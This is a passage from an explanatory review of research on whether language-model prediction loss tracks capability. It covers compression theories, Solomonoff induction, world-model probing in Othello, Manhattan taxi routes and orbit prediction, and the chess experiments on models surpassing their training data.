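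The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a comparison. Researchers used CoQA, a set of conversational questions, to compare models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4. Among models with the same loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama did better, but when the researchers measured loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. The details of the test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

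These results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who averaged scores over several benchmarks and used larger models and text that suited the task. Small models often score close to chance on hard tasks, and a trend can be hard to see when models have similar losses. In one study, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed unrelated to loss, but Lourie and colleagues found that this was only because the models' losses were too similar. Still, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes reliable prediction of task performance as an unsolved problem.

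Loss is a better guide when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others, which found that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes, designs and tokenizers differ. This result and Schaeffer and Koyejo's weak correlations can both be roughly true, though they seem to conflict. A tenfold increase in size changes the loss and the scores so much that the tokenizer's effect is hard to see. Among models of nearly the same size, the tokenizer may account for most of the difference in loss.

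### Equal loss, different ability

With artificial data, researchers can compare models whose losses are almost exactly equal. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated text from processes whose true probabilities they could calculate, including a randomly constructed grammar. They trained networks until the loss was close to the lowest possible value. Most of these networks predicted a hidden word from the words on both sides, rather than predicting the next token. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal representations and tested whether it could identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

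| Source of the representations | Loss (lowest possible: 3.196) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to make the representations less useful | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The exact probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row, a perfect predictor that contains nothing except its predictions, has the best loss and the worst accuracy. Ordinary networks did better because, in learning to predict, they had learned to represent some of the sentence's structure in a form that a simple classifier could use. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy continued to improve after the loss had stopped falling. Larger networks were 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, depending on the data.

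Their explanation is that training favours flat solutions, in which small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They proved, under certain assumptions, that the standard training method keeps moving towards flatter solutions after reaching the lowest loss. In their experiments, flatter networks also had more useful representations. A larger network has more possible solutions, so training can find a flatter one.

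This is strong evidence that the loss doesn't determine what a network has learned internally. But the difference matters mainly when someone builds on those internal representations, for example by training the network further. Two models that gave identical probabilities after every prompt would give equally good answers, however different they were inside. On real text, where no one has reached the lowest possible loss, two models with the same average loss can also differ in which tokens they predict well.

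### Are the last bits the deepest?

Suppose that a model learns to draw a certain kind of inference. This raises the probability it gives to the right token from 1/64 to 1/2, which saves 5 bits, but the inference is needed for only one token in 10,000. The average loss falls by

5 / 10,000 = 0.0005 bits per token

If the model's loss was 2.3 bits per token, it is now 2.2995. But on a benchmark of such inferences, the model would go from almost always failing to being right about half the time. A second model could lower its loss more without learning the inference. If it gave every token a probability 0.1% higher, such as 0.5005 instead of 0.5, it would save 0.0014 bits per token, nearly three times as much.

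Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that tiny reductions in a model's loss matter most. A model first learns which letters are common, which reduces its loss from 8 bits per character to about 5. It then learns spelling, which words occur together, and grammar. By the time it reaches about 2 bits, its sentences have begun to make sense, and further improvement depends more and more on meaning. Branwen's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that can't tell whether to write "he" or "she" loses 1 bit on a sentence of some 70 characters, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that a character is dead lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen concluded that "the last bits are deepest", and that only true understanding would be enough for ideal prediction.

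The calculation above supports the claim that a tiny drop in loss can represent a major ability. But such a drop isn't enough to show that a model has gained one, because learning more names and set phrases also saves bits, often more than reasoning does.

Branwen estimated that humans predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and argued that if a model reached this level and predicted every string as well as a person could, it would be hard to deny that it truly understood. Models have since reached about this level on some texts but still reason worse than people. The argument therefore depends on the model matching people on every string, and we can't tell from an average whether it does.

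Branwen also had doubts about the argument. Learning the deeper patterns might have taken more text than exists, or models might have gone on memorizing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded Branwen because it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Its loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's. Branwen wrote that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in natural-log units, equal to about 2.5 bits. The new abilities therefore came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Branwen thought.

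Nost accepted that a perfect model of human text would have a large share of human abilities, but questioned how soon larger models would acquire them, because the important ones might depend on a final reduction in loss too small to distinguish from chance variation in the test text. The difference in our example is large enough to detect. If two models' losses on a token typically differ by about 1 bit, a test on 16 million tokens can detect an average difference of 0.0005 bits. Nost also predicted that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. Later models have disproved this, although reinforcement learning contributed to their abilities.

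A skill that saves a tiny fraction of a bit per token can still save many bits over a whole training set. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, over which a saving of 0.0005 bits per token comes to 700 million bits, or about 88 MB. An ideal compressor would learn the skill if it could describe it in less than that. A more broadly useful skill that saves half a bit on one token in fifty lowers the loss by 0.01 bits per token, twenty times as much. This gives some reason to expect next-token training to favour general skills, but doesn't guarantee that the training method will find them.

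### Better answers, worse compression

Further training can make a model more useful but worse at compressing ordinary text. Huang and colleagues excluded models trained this way because they are no longer meant to predict arbitrary text, only suitable responses to requests. Suppose a web page lists quiz questions. After "What is the capital of France?", a base model might assign a probability of 1/4 to another question coming next. An assistant trained to answer questions might assign it only 1/1000. If another question does come next, the assistant needs about 10 bits to encode it where the base model needs 2, although most people would prefer the assistant.

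How well a base model compresses text can still help predict how well an assistant built from it will perform. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that a LLaMA base model's loss is related to its mathematics scores after further training. But once that training has begun, loss on ordinary text is no longer a good measure of improvement.

### Keeping only what matters

Lossless compression preserves every detail of a text, including details that don't help with any task, while lossy compression discards some details. Conklin's *i am, myself, a lossy compression* (2026) gives the example of a photograph that takes up about 25 MB uncompressed and 3 MB as a JPEG, a format that leaves out fine variations in colour that people hardly notice. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to what a language model stores internally about its input text.

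They use a theory called the information bottleneck. Let X be the text so far, Y the text that follows, and Z the model's internal representation. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the average number of bits that Z reveals about X. The best representation minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much a bit of information about the future is worth. Suppose that the text so far settles three independent yes-or-no facts, but only one of them affects what comes next. A representation that stores all three contains 3 bits about the past and 1 bit about the future, a ratio of 1/3. If it drops the two irrelevant facts, the ratio rises to 1 and the predictions stay just as good.

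Conklin and colleagues estimated this ratio at different stages of training for OLMo2, a family of openly documented models. In the 7-billion-weight version, the representations first gained information about the text that followed. Then, as the loss levelled off, they lost information about the preceding text, and the ratio moved closer to 1. The 1-billion-weight version completed only the first phase.

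The researchers then compared 47 openly available models on six benchmarks. The ratio correlated with average performance at 0.52, while information about the future alone correlated at only 0.08. The ratio predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions. Instruction following depended instead on how well the representations distinguished responses people preferred from those they rejected. Further training could strengthen this distinction while barely changing how much the representations stored about the text.

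A correlation of 0.52 is much weaker than Huang and colleagues' −0.93, though the models and benchmarks were different. The estimates are also rough, because measuring information about a whole context is impractical and the researchers mostly considered only one to three tokens at a time. Earlier studies had found that small networks can do well on new data without going through a compression phase. The theory offers a plausible account of what training discards, but it doesn't yet predict ability better than the loss does.

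*From Entropy to Epiplexity* separates useful structure from noise in the data rather than in the model. It considers all programs that can calculate the probability of the data X within a time limit T, and takes the program P that minimizes

length of P + expected log loss of P on X

This is a two-part code with a limit on computing time. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with limited time can learn. The expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

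Fair coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives each toss a probability of 1/2 and no program predicts them better. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. The output of a pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, but if one-way functions exist, it has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer with limited computing time.

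This helps explain why compressed size alone doesn't show how much a model can learn from a text. Suppose the best code for each of two datasets takes 1,000 megabits. One might consist of a 1-megabit program and 999 megabits of noise, and the other of a 100-megabit program and 900 megabits of noise. The second would then contain a hundred times as much structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that presenting the same data in a harder order can worsen training loss but improve results on unfamiliar tasks, because the model has to learn more structure. It also finds that epiplexity helps explain why training on text transfers more widely to other tasks than training on images.

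Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn, regardless of what the structure is good for, and the paper warns that a high value doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. For example, a large collection of chess games contains a lot of learnable structure, but most of it wouldn't help a model translate French. A later paper, *Compositional Objectives* (2026), studies an approximation to epiplexity that developers could use as a training objective, and finds that a criterion that is good for extracting structure isn't necessarily good for making that structure useful.

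## Does next-token training make a model infer the process behind its data?

Epiplexity doesn't identify what structure a model learns from a text. Sutskever has said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes this as a natural but informal intuition. The idea is that a good enough predictor must have recovered the process that generated its data. On this view, someone who predicts the moves in a board game well enough must have worked out the rules and be tracking the pieces, because nothing else would give equally good predictions.

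The best-known contrary view comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who described ChatGPT in the *New Yorker* in February 2023 as a blurry JPEG of the web that keeps an approximation of the original and fills the gaps with something plausible. Chiang accepted that the best compression takes understanding. For example, the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. But the models of the time often got sums with large numbers wrong, so Chiang concluded that they hadn't found the rules. Current models have little trouble with such sums, though further training has helped them, so the example no longer settles the question.

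Most of the experiments use data from coins, games, street maps or planetary orbits, because the researchers know exactly what process produced it. Nobody can write down the process behind ordinary text, so text doesn't allow a clean test of whether a model has inferred it.

### The best predictor is a mixture of sources

Suppose that the training texts come from many sources. Let w(ν) be the share of texts that come from source ν, and let ν(x) be the probability that this source produces the text x. A text picked at random from the whole collection is then x with probability

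ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

This is a Bayesian mixture like Solomonoff's, except that its weights come from the training data and not from the lengths of programs. Since ξ gives the true probabilities, a network that reaches the lowest possible loss must give the next token, a, the probability

ξ(a | x) = Σ w(ν | x) ν(a | x), where w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x)

The sources that best predicted the text so far gain weight, as Solomonoff's hypotheses do. Nobody has to tell the network which source a text came from, or even that there are separate sources. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* credits the argument to a 2019 paper by Pedro Ortega and colleagues.

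For example, suppose each training sequence comes from a different coin, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally common. After h heads in n tosses, the mixture gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. Now suppose a second network trains on only two kinds of coin, equally common, one that comes up heads 30% of the time and one that comes up heads 70% of the time.

| Tosses so far | Probability of heads after training on all biases | Probability of heads after training on 30% and 70% coins |
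|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.687 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| 100 heads in 100 | 0.990 | 0.700 |

Both networks adapt to a coin they have never seen, which is a simple case of in-context learning. The adaptation has to happen in the calculation that turns the prompt into a prediction, and that calculation can reach the lowest loss only if it gives the same result as updating w(ν | x). In the same way, a prompt that lists English words with their French translations raises the weight of sources in which such lists continue with another translation. The bound on mixtures implies that not knowing the task in advance adds at most 20 bits to the total loss, even if the task makes up only a millionth of the training data.

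The last row of the table shows the limits of this kind of learning. The second network never gives heads a probability above 70%, however many heads it sees, because no coin in its training data had a higher chance of heads. Tim Genewein and colleagues showed in 2025 that every task with a positive weight in the training mixture has some prompt that singles it out, but that no prompt can single out a task outside the mixture.

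The derivation is exact, but it covers only the predictions of a network that has reached the lowest loss. It doesn't show that training reaches that loss, or that such a network contains anything resembling a list of sources. For text from the web, it is also unclear what counts as one source.

### Tests against the exact answer

For a few families of sources, known methods calculate the mixture's predictions exactly, so researchers can compare a trained network's predictions with the exact ones. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes several such tests by Google DeepMind. In the earliest test, LSTMs trained on tosses of many different coins matched the exact predictions on new sequences. Their internal states also matched the counts of heads and tails that the exact method uses.

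In a harder version, the coin's bias changes without warning. After a run of surprising tosses, the predictor has to weigh how likely it is that the bias has changed against how likely it is that the run was luck. Over 256 tosses, the total loss of LSTMs and transformers differed from that of the exact method by only around 0.01 natural-log units. The networks dropped their old estimates quickly after a change. A network trained on one pattern of changes did less well on another, as does the exact method for the first pattern. The networks had therefore learned how often to expect changes as well as how to respond to them.

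Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, moved on to variable-order Markov sources, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols just before it. For example, if the last symbol is a 1, the probability might depend on that symbol alone, but if it is a 0, the probability might also depend on the two symbols before it. The exact method, Context Tree Weighting, averages over all such patterns of dependence that reach back up to a chosen number of symbols. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. Memorization can't explain this, because training used 64 million sequences of 256 symbols, and 2^256 such sequences are possible.

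Grau-Moya and colleagues then tried to train a network to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. That predictor gives each sequence the probability that a random program would output it, so a network that reached the lowest possible loss on enough such outputs would match it. To make this practical, they used a tiny programming language with seven instructions, stopped each program after 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so they changed the odds of choosing each instruction to make interesting programs 137 times more common. They proved that changing the odds like this amounts to choosing a different universal machine, much as Sterkenburg had argued about biased bits.

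Nobody can calculate the exact predictions of Solomonoff's predictor, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on its loss. This limit is the length of the program that produced the sequence, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, although they never saw the programs, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. But the limit is loose, because many programs can produce the same output. The researchers also gave networks trained on random programs 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The transformers were slightly more accurate than random guessing.

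The exact matches are strong evidence that ordinary next-symbol training can produce Bayesian prediction, at least when the family of sources is simple and data is unlimited. The results for random programs are much weaker evidence of universal prediction, which Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee. They also point out that human text has the advantage of containing the tasks people care about, while random programs seldom produce anything like them.

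### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) presents a proof that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei turn a language model into a set of programs that output a given text, x. Each program consists of the model's weights, the text as compressed by arithmetic coding with the model's predictions, the number of tokens to decode, and a random seed for continuing the text. These programs are among those that contribute to Solomonoff's M(x), so the sum of their contributions, M̄(x), can't be larger than M(x). Training lowers the log loss, which shortens the compressed text and brings M̄(x) closer to M(x).

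But this is true of any computable predictor, and it doesn't show that M̄(x) ever gets close to M(x). For predictions, Wan and Mei derive

M̄(a | x) ≈ t² / (4(t + 1)²) × P(a | x)

where t is the number of tokens so far and P is the language model's own probability. The factor in front of P is the same for every token, so it disappears when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. (The 4 is there only because they allow 2 extra bits per token for arithmetic coding, which needs about 2 for the whole text.) The formula therefore says that M̄ makes the same predictions as the language model from which Wan and Mei built it. It would hold just as well for an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. The important step is from M̄ to Solomonoff's M, and there they simply write that the two predictions are approximately equal.

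Wan and Mei also leave the weights out of the programs' length by building them into the universal machine. The invariance theorem allows this, but the ignored constant is then the size of the weights, about 14 GB for LLaMA-7B. This is open to Sterkenburg's objection that any computable predictor counts as an approximation if we choose the machine to suit it. Guided by the theory, Wan and Mei put the examples that a model predicted least confidently into its prompt, and found that it then classified messages and news articles more accurately. The result is useful, but it doesn't settle the matter, because under most theories of learning we would expect unfamiliar examples to be more informative than familiar ones.

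### What happens short of the optimum?

Real networks never reach the lowest possible loss, and they are used on texts unlike those they trained on. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as any in training. Context Tree Weighting works at any length, but the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the transformers failed badly, probably because a transformer receives a code for each position and had never trained on the codes beyond 256. Training had measured the networks' predictions only up to that point. The source doesn't change there, so a network that had recovered the process in a general form would have kept predicting as well as before.

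Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much of the mixture's guarantee survives when a network only approximates it. Suppose that the network's expected total loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. On a source with weight w, its expected loss then exceeds that of the true source by at most

1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

For the exact mixture, the limit is log₂(1/w). The new term, η/w, is large for rare sources because errors on them hardly affect the average. Suppose a model uses 0.01 bits per token more than the ideal on texts of 1,000 tokens, or 10 extra bits per text. If one text in a thousand involves a certain kind of reasoning, those texts could account for the whole excess. Each would then take about 10,000 extra bits, or 10 per token, which is about the number of bits needed to identify one of a thousand equally likely tokens.

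Li and Teng prove that this term is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a constant factor. They also prove that the extra squared error is only of order η when averaged over sources in proportion to their weights. So a network whose loss is close to the ideal can do very well on typical tasks and very badly on rare ones. If a task is C times more common in use than in training, the limit grows roughly in proportion to C. This gives developers a reason to add more training examples of important but rare tasks.

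Large language models are too complicated to compare with an exact mixture. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead tested for the martingale property, which a Bayesian predictor must have when it assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a coin has come up heads 35 times in 50 tosses. The mixture over all biases gives heads a probability of 36/52, or 0.692, on the next toss. If the predictor then generates the next 25 tosses by drawing each from its own predictions, its probability of heads on the toss after those will vary from run to run. The average over many runs must still be 0.692, because the generated tosses contain no new information.

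Falck and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 real coin tosses and 25 invented ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. After 100 invented tosses, more of them fell outside it. In one test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the data described patients' symptoms in words. A Bayesian predictor should also become more certain at a known rate as it sees more data. Mistral and the larger version of GPT-3 came close to this rate, but Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became certain too slowly.

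Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the lowest possible loss, so the deviations measure how far the models are from that loss. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute with any real model.

Another weakness of the test is that it requires a predictor to be certain that order doesn't matter, which training on web text doesn't justify. A person who types out a list of 0s and 1s may fall into a pattern, so even an exact mixture over web text might fail the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been further trained to follow instructions, which the researchers suggest may explain why they did worse than GPT-3 on the coins. The results show only that some base models predict coin flips in a roughly Bayesian way over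 short stretches.

### Boards and beliefs inside networks

Two networks can make the same predictions in different ways, so researchers have also looked inside them. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on records of randomly generated games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. Each record listed only the squares played, and the researchers never gave the network the board or the rules. After training, the moves it predicted were almost always legal. The researchers then trained probes, small networks used to read a particular fact from another network's internal numbers. The probes could identify whether each square was empty, black or white.

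A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal numbers so that the probe read a different disc on one square, and the network's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board. Training on moves alone had produced a representation of the board that the network used.

Shai and colleagues started from a theory of what a predictor has to keep track of. One of their examples is a source that endlessly repeats three steps, outputting a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know which step comes next. The best they can do is assign each step a probability and update this set of probabilities, called a belief state, after every digit.

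| Digits seen | Probability that the next step is the fixed 0 | The fixed 1 | The random digit | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

After either 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the two beliefs differ, because after 01 the reader also knows that the digit after next will be a 0. A predictor that kept only its probabilities for the next digit would lose this information.

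Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources of this type and looked for the belief states inside them. One source had three hidden states, so each belief consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. When the researchers fitted a linear formula to predict the correct beliefs from the 64 numbers at the network's last layer, the predictions formed the same fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the formula on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence.

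A second source produced two random digits followed by a digit showing whether they differed. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information about digits further ahead, although it was trained only to predict the next one. However, these sources are tiny, and this kind of test shows that the beliefs are present in a simple form but not whether the network uses them.

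### A map of Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves without tracking much of the game's state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Testing whether a predictor tracks the state requires looking at longer continuations.

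Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as north or southeast. One transformer was trained only on shortest routes, one on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one on random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn. The first also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

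The researchers then compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after either one. They called the score on this test compression precision. They also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' chosen turns with other legal ones.

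| Training routes | Compression precision (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections identifiable inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

Even for the network trained on random walks, a map reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map close to the real one, so random errors alone didn't explain these streets. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

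Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. The last column of the table, from their paper, gives the share of intersections that they could recognize from a network's internal numbers at least 90% of the time. For the random-walk network, this was nearly all of them. When they replaced its internal numbers with those for another intersection next to the destination, the network made the right final turn from there in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. The network also stored most of the connections between intersections and a separate signal for the direction of the destination.

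Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the network losing track of the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of numbers. On unusually long trips far from the destination, which are very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for a different one can replace it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every turn, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression precision rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, though a precision of 0.69 still leaves considerable incoherence.

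The reply applies only to random walks. The other two networks identified few intersections reliably, so their failures on detours do reflect poor maps. More data alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the network trained on altered distances had 14 times as much text as the one trained on shortest routes and did no better. Random walks show where all the legal turns lead, including many that shortest routes leave out, so a network may be able to predict shortest routes well without a complete map. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they retested Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The network trained on random games treated different move sequences leading to the same board alike, but the one trained on championship games mostly didn't.

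Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression precision was only 0.21, meaning it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. Most of the other models solved more than 80% of the puzzles, and none had a precision above 0.53.

### Kepler without Newton

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also acts on everything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also infer the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

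The researchers tested the network by training it further to predict the force on each planet, then searching for a formula that summarized its predictions. A physicist who knows Newton's laws needs few examples to work out the forces in a new solar system. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different nonsensical formulas, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). It found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

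The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the network. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path, so a network that sees only positions can hardly learn the force. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and Kepler's laws predict the data about as well as Newton's. But these points don't explain why the network's answers followed a different formula in each sample.

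Vafa and colleagues found a similar result for Othello. They took a network trained to predict moves and trained it to reconstruct the whole board. Its boards were often wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves. The network seemed to have kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network also stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. They consider this useful because confusing two such intersections doesn't lead to an illegal turn.

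Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure with orbits to the way positions were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network started training with no information about which positions were close together. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead of tokens. They also added small errors to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct its own mistakes.

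With these changes, what the network learned depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes scored 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which calculates each step from the planet's current position and motion. The high score for the force is weaker evidence for Newton's method than it seems, because the force in this simulation depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether the network used the force to make its predictions.

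The networks given more of the past also predicted better, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors than a calculation from two points. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured a Keplerian model. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian model could work in situations very different from its training data, but they didn't test this.

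## How much general capability can next-token training deliver?

A network trained on orbits learns only as much physics as it needs to predict them. By the same reasoning, a network trained on human writing might learn only what the writers knew. Next-token training could then produce a model with the combined knowledge of millions of people, but no ability that all of them lacked.

### Can a predictor surpass the people it predicts?

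Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. He therefore rejects the argument that a model never needs abilities humans lack in order to imitate them.

Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, such as 8633 = 89 × 97. The author picked two primes and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what follows. If the primes have 1,000 digits each, multiplying them is still easy for a computer, but factoring the product is far beyond any published method. A model that could factor it would need almost no bits to encode the first factor, instead of about 3,300. Next-token training therefore favours the ability to factor, which the author never used.

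Yudkowsky's other examples are more ordinary. Scientists learn their results by running an experiment, but a model has to predict the results section without running it. A person can make an arithmetic slip without understanding why, but predicting that slip takes knowledge of both the right answer and the person's weaknesses. An author may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

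Yudkowsky also wrote that the models' task is harder than being an actual human. Critics in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* object that the comparison makes little sense, because brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard. Another commenter sees no reason to think real networks can get anywhere near perfect prediction. Neither objection refutes Yudkowsky's narrower point that the training objective still favours improvement after a model reaches the human level. But an objective can favour an ability that no efficient program could have, such as predicting the pseudorandom texts whose key comes last.

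Models already predict text better than people do, but a model could encode more knowledge than people have and still write no better than they do. For example, if 30% of people get a question wrong, an ideal predictor that samples its answers from its predicted probabilities will also get it wrong 30% of the time.

### What chess shows about the ceiling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this limit. They assume that several experts produced the training data and that each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer. A network with the lowest possible loss then gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities. If it picks its answers at random with those probabilities,

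network's expected score = average of the experts' expected scores ≤ best expert's expected score

Lowering the model's temperature can avoid the limit. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely option, and near zero it almost always picks that option. This works like a majority vote among the people whose choices the model learned to predict. Suppose one chess player always finds the best move in openings and another always finds it in endgames, but each picks at random among five moves in the other phase. If the two phases are equally common, each player finds the best move 60% of the time. A network trained to predict both players' moves gives the best move a probability of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 in both phases and every other move 0.1. If it samples from these probabilities, it is right 60% of the time, but if it picks the most likely move, it is always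 right. The vote doesn't help where most players make the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with transformers of 50 million weights, trained to predict the next character in records of chess games from Lichess. The networks saw the moves but not the board or the rules. Each network trained on games by players below a certain rating. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

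The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. In common positions, those players' moves varied less than weaker players' did, so there was probably less random error to average out. Most of the improvement from a low temperature came in a small number of positions where the network avoided a serious mistake. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is about removing errors, and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes removing errors from selecting the right source for each question and from generalizing beyond what any source could do.

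How capable a network can become also depends on whose output it predicts. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching through continuations as Stockfish does.

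| Network trained to predict | Rating of its source | Network's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Moves by players rated up to 1000 | 1000 | about 1500 |
| Moves by players rated up to 1300 | 1300 | about 1500 |
| Moves by players rated up to 1500 | 1500 | not above 1500 |
| Stockfish's estimates | 2713 against bots | 2299 against bots, 2895 against people |

The 2895 rating is grandmaster level in fast games. Memorization can't explain it, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. The rating may slightly overstate the network's strength, because Stockfish helped it choose moves when it was already winning easily. The most direct comparison is in games against bots, where the network was about 400 points weaker than its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues think the method is unlikely to produce a network much stronger than its teacher.

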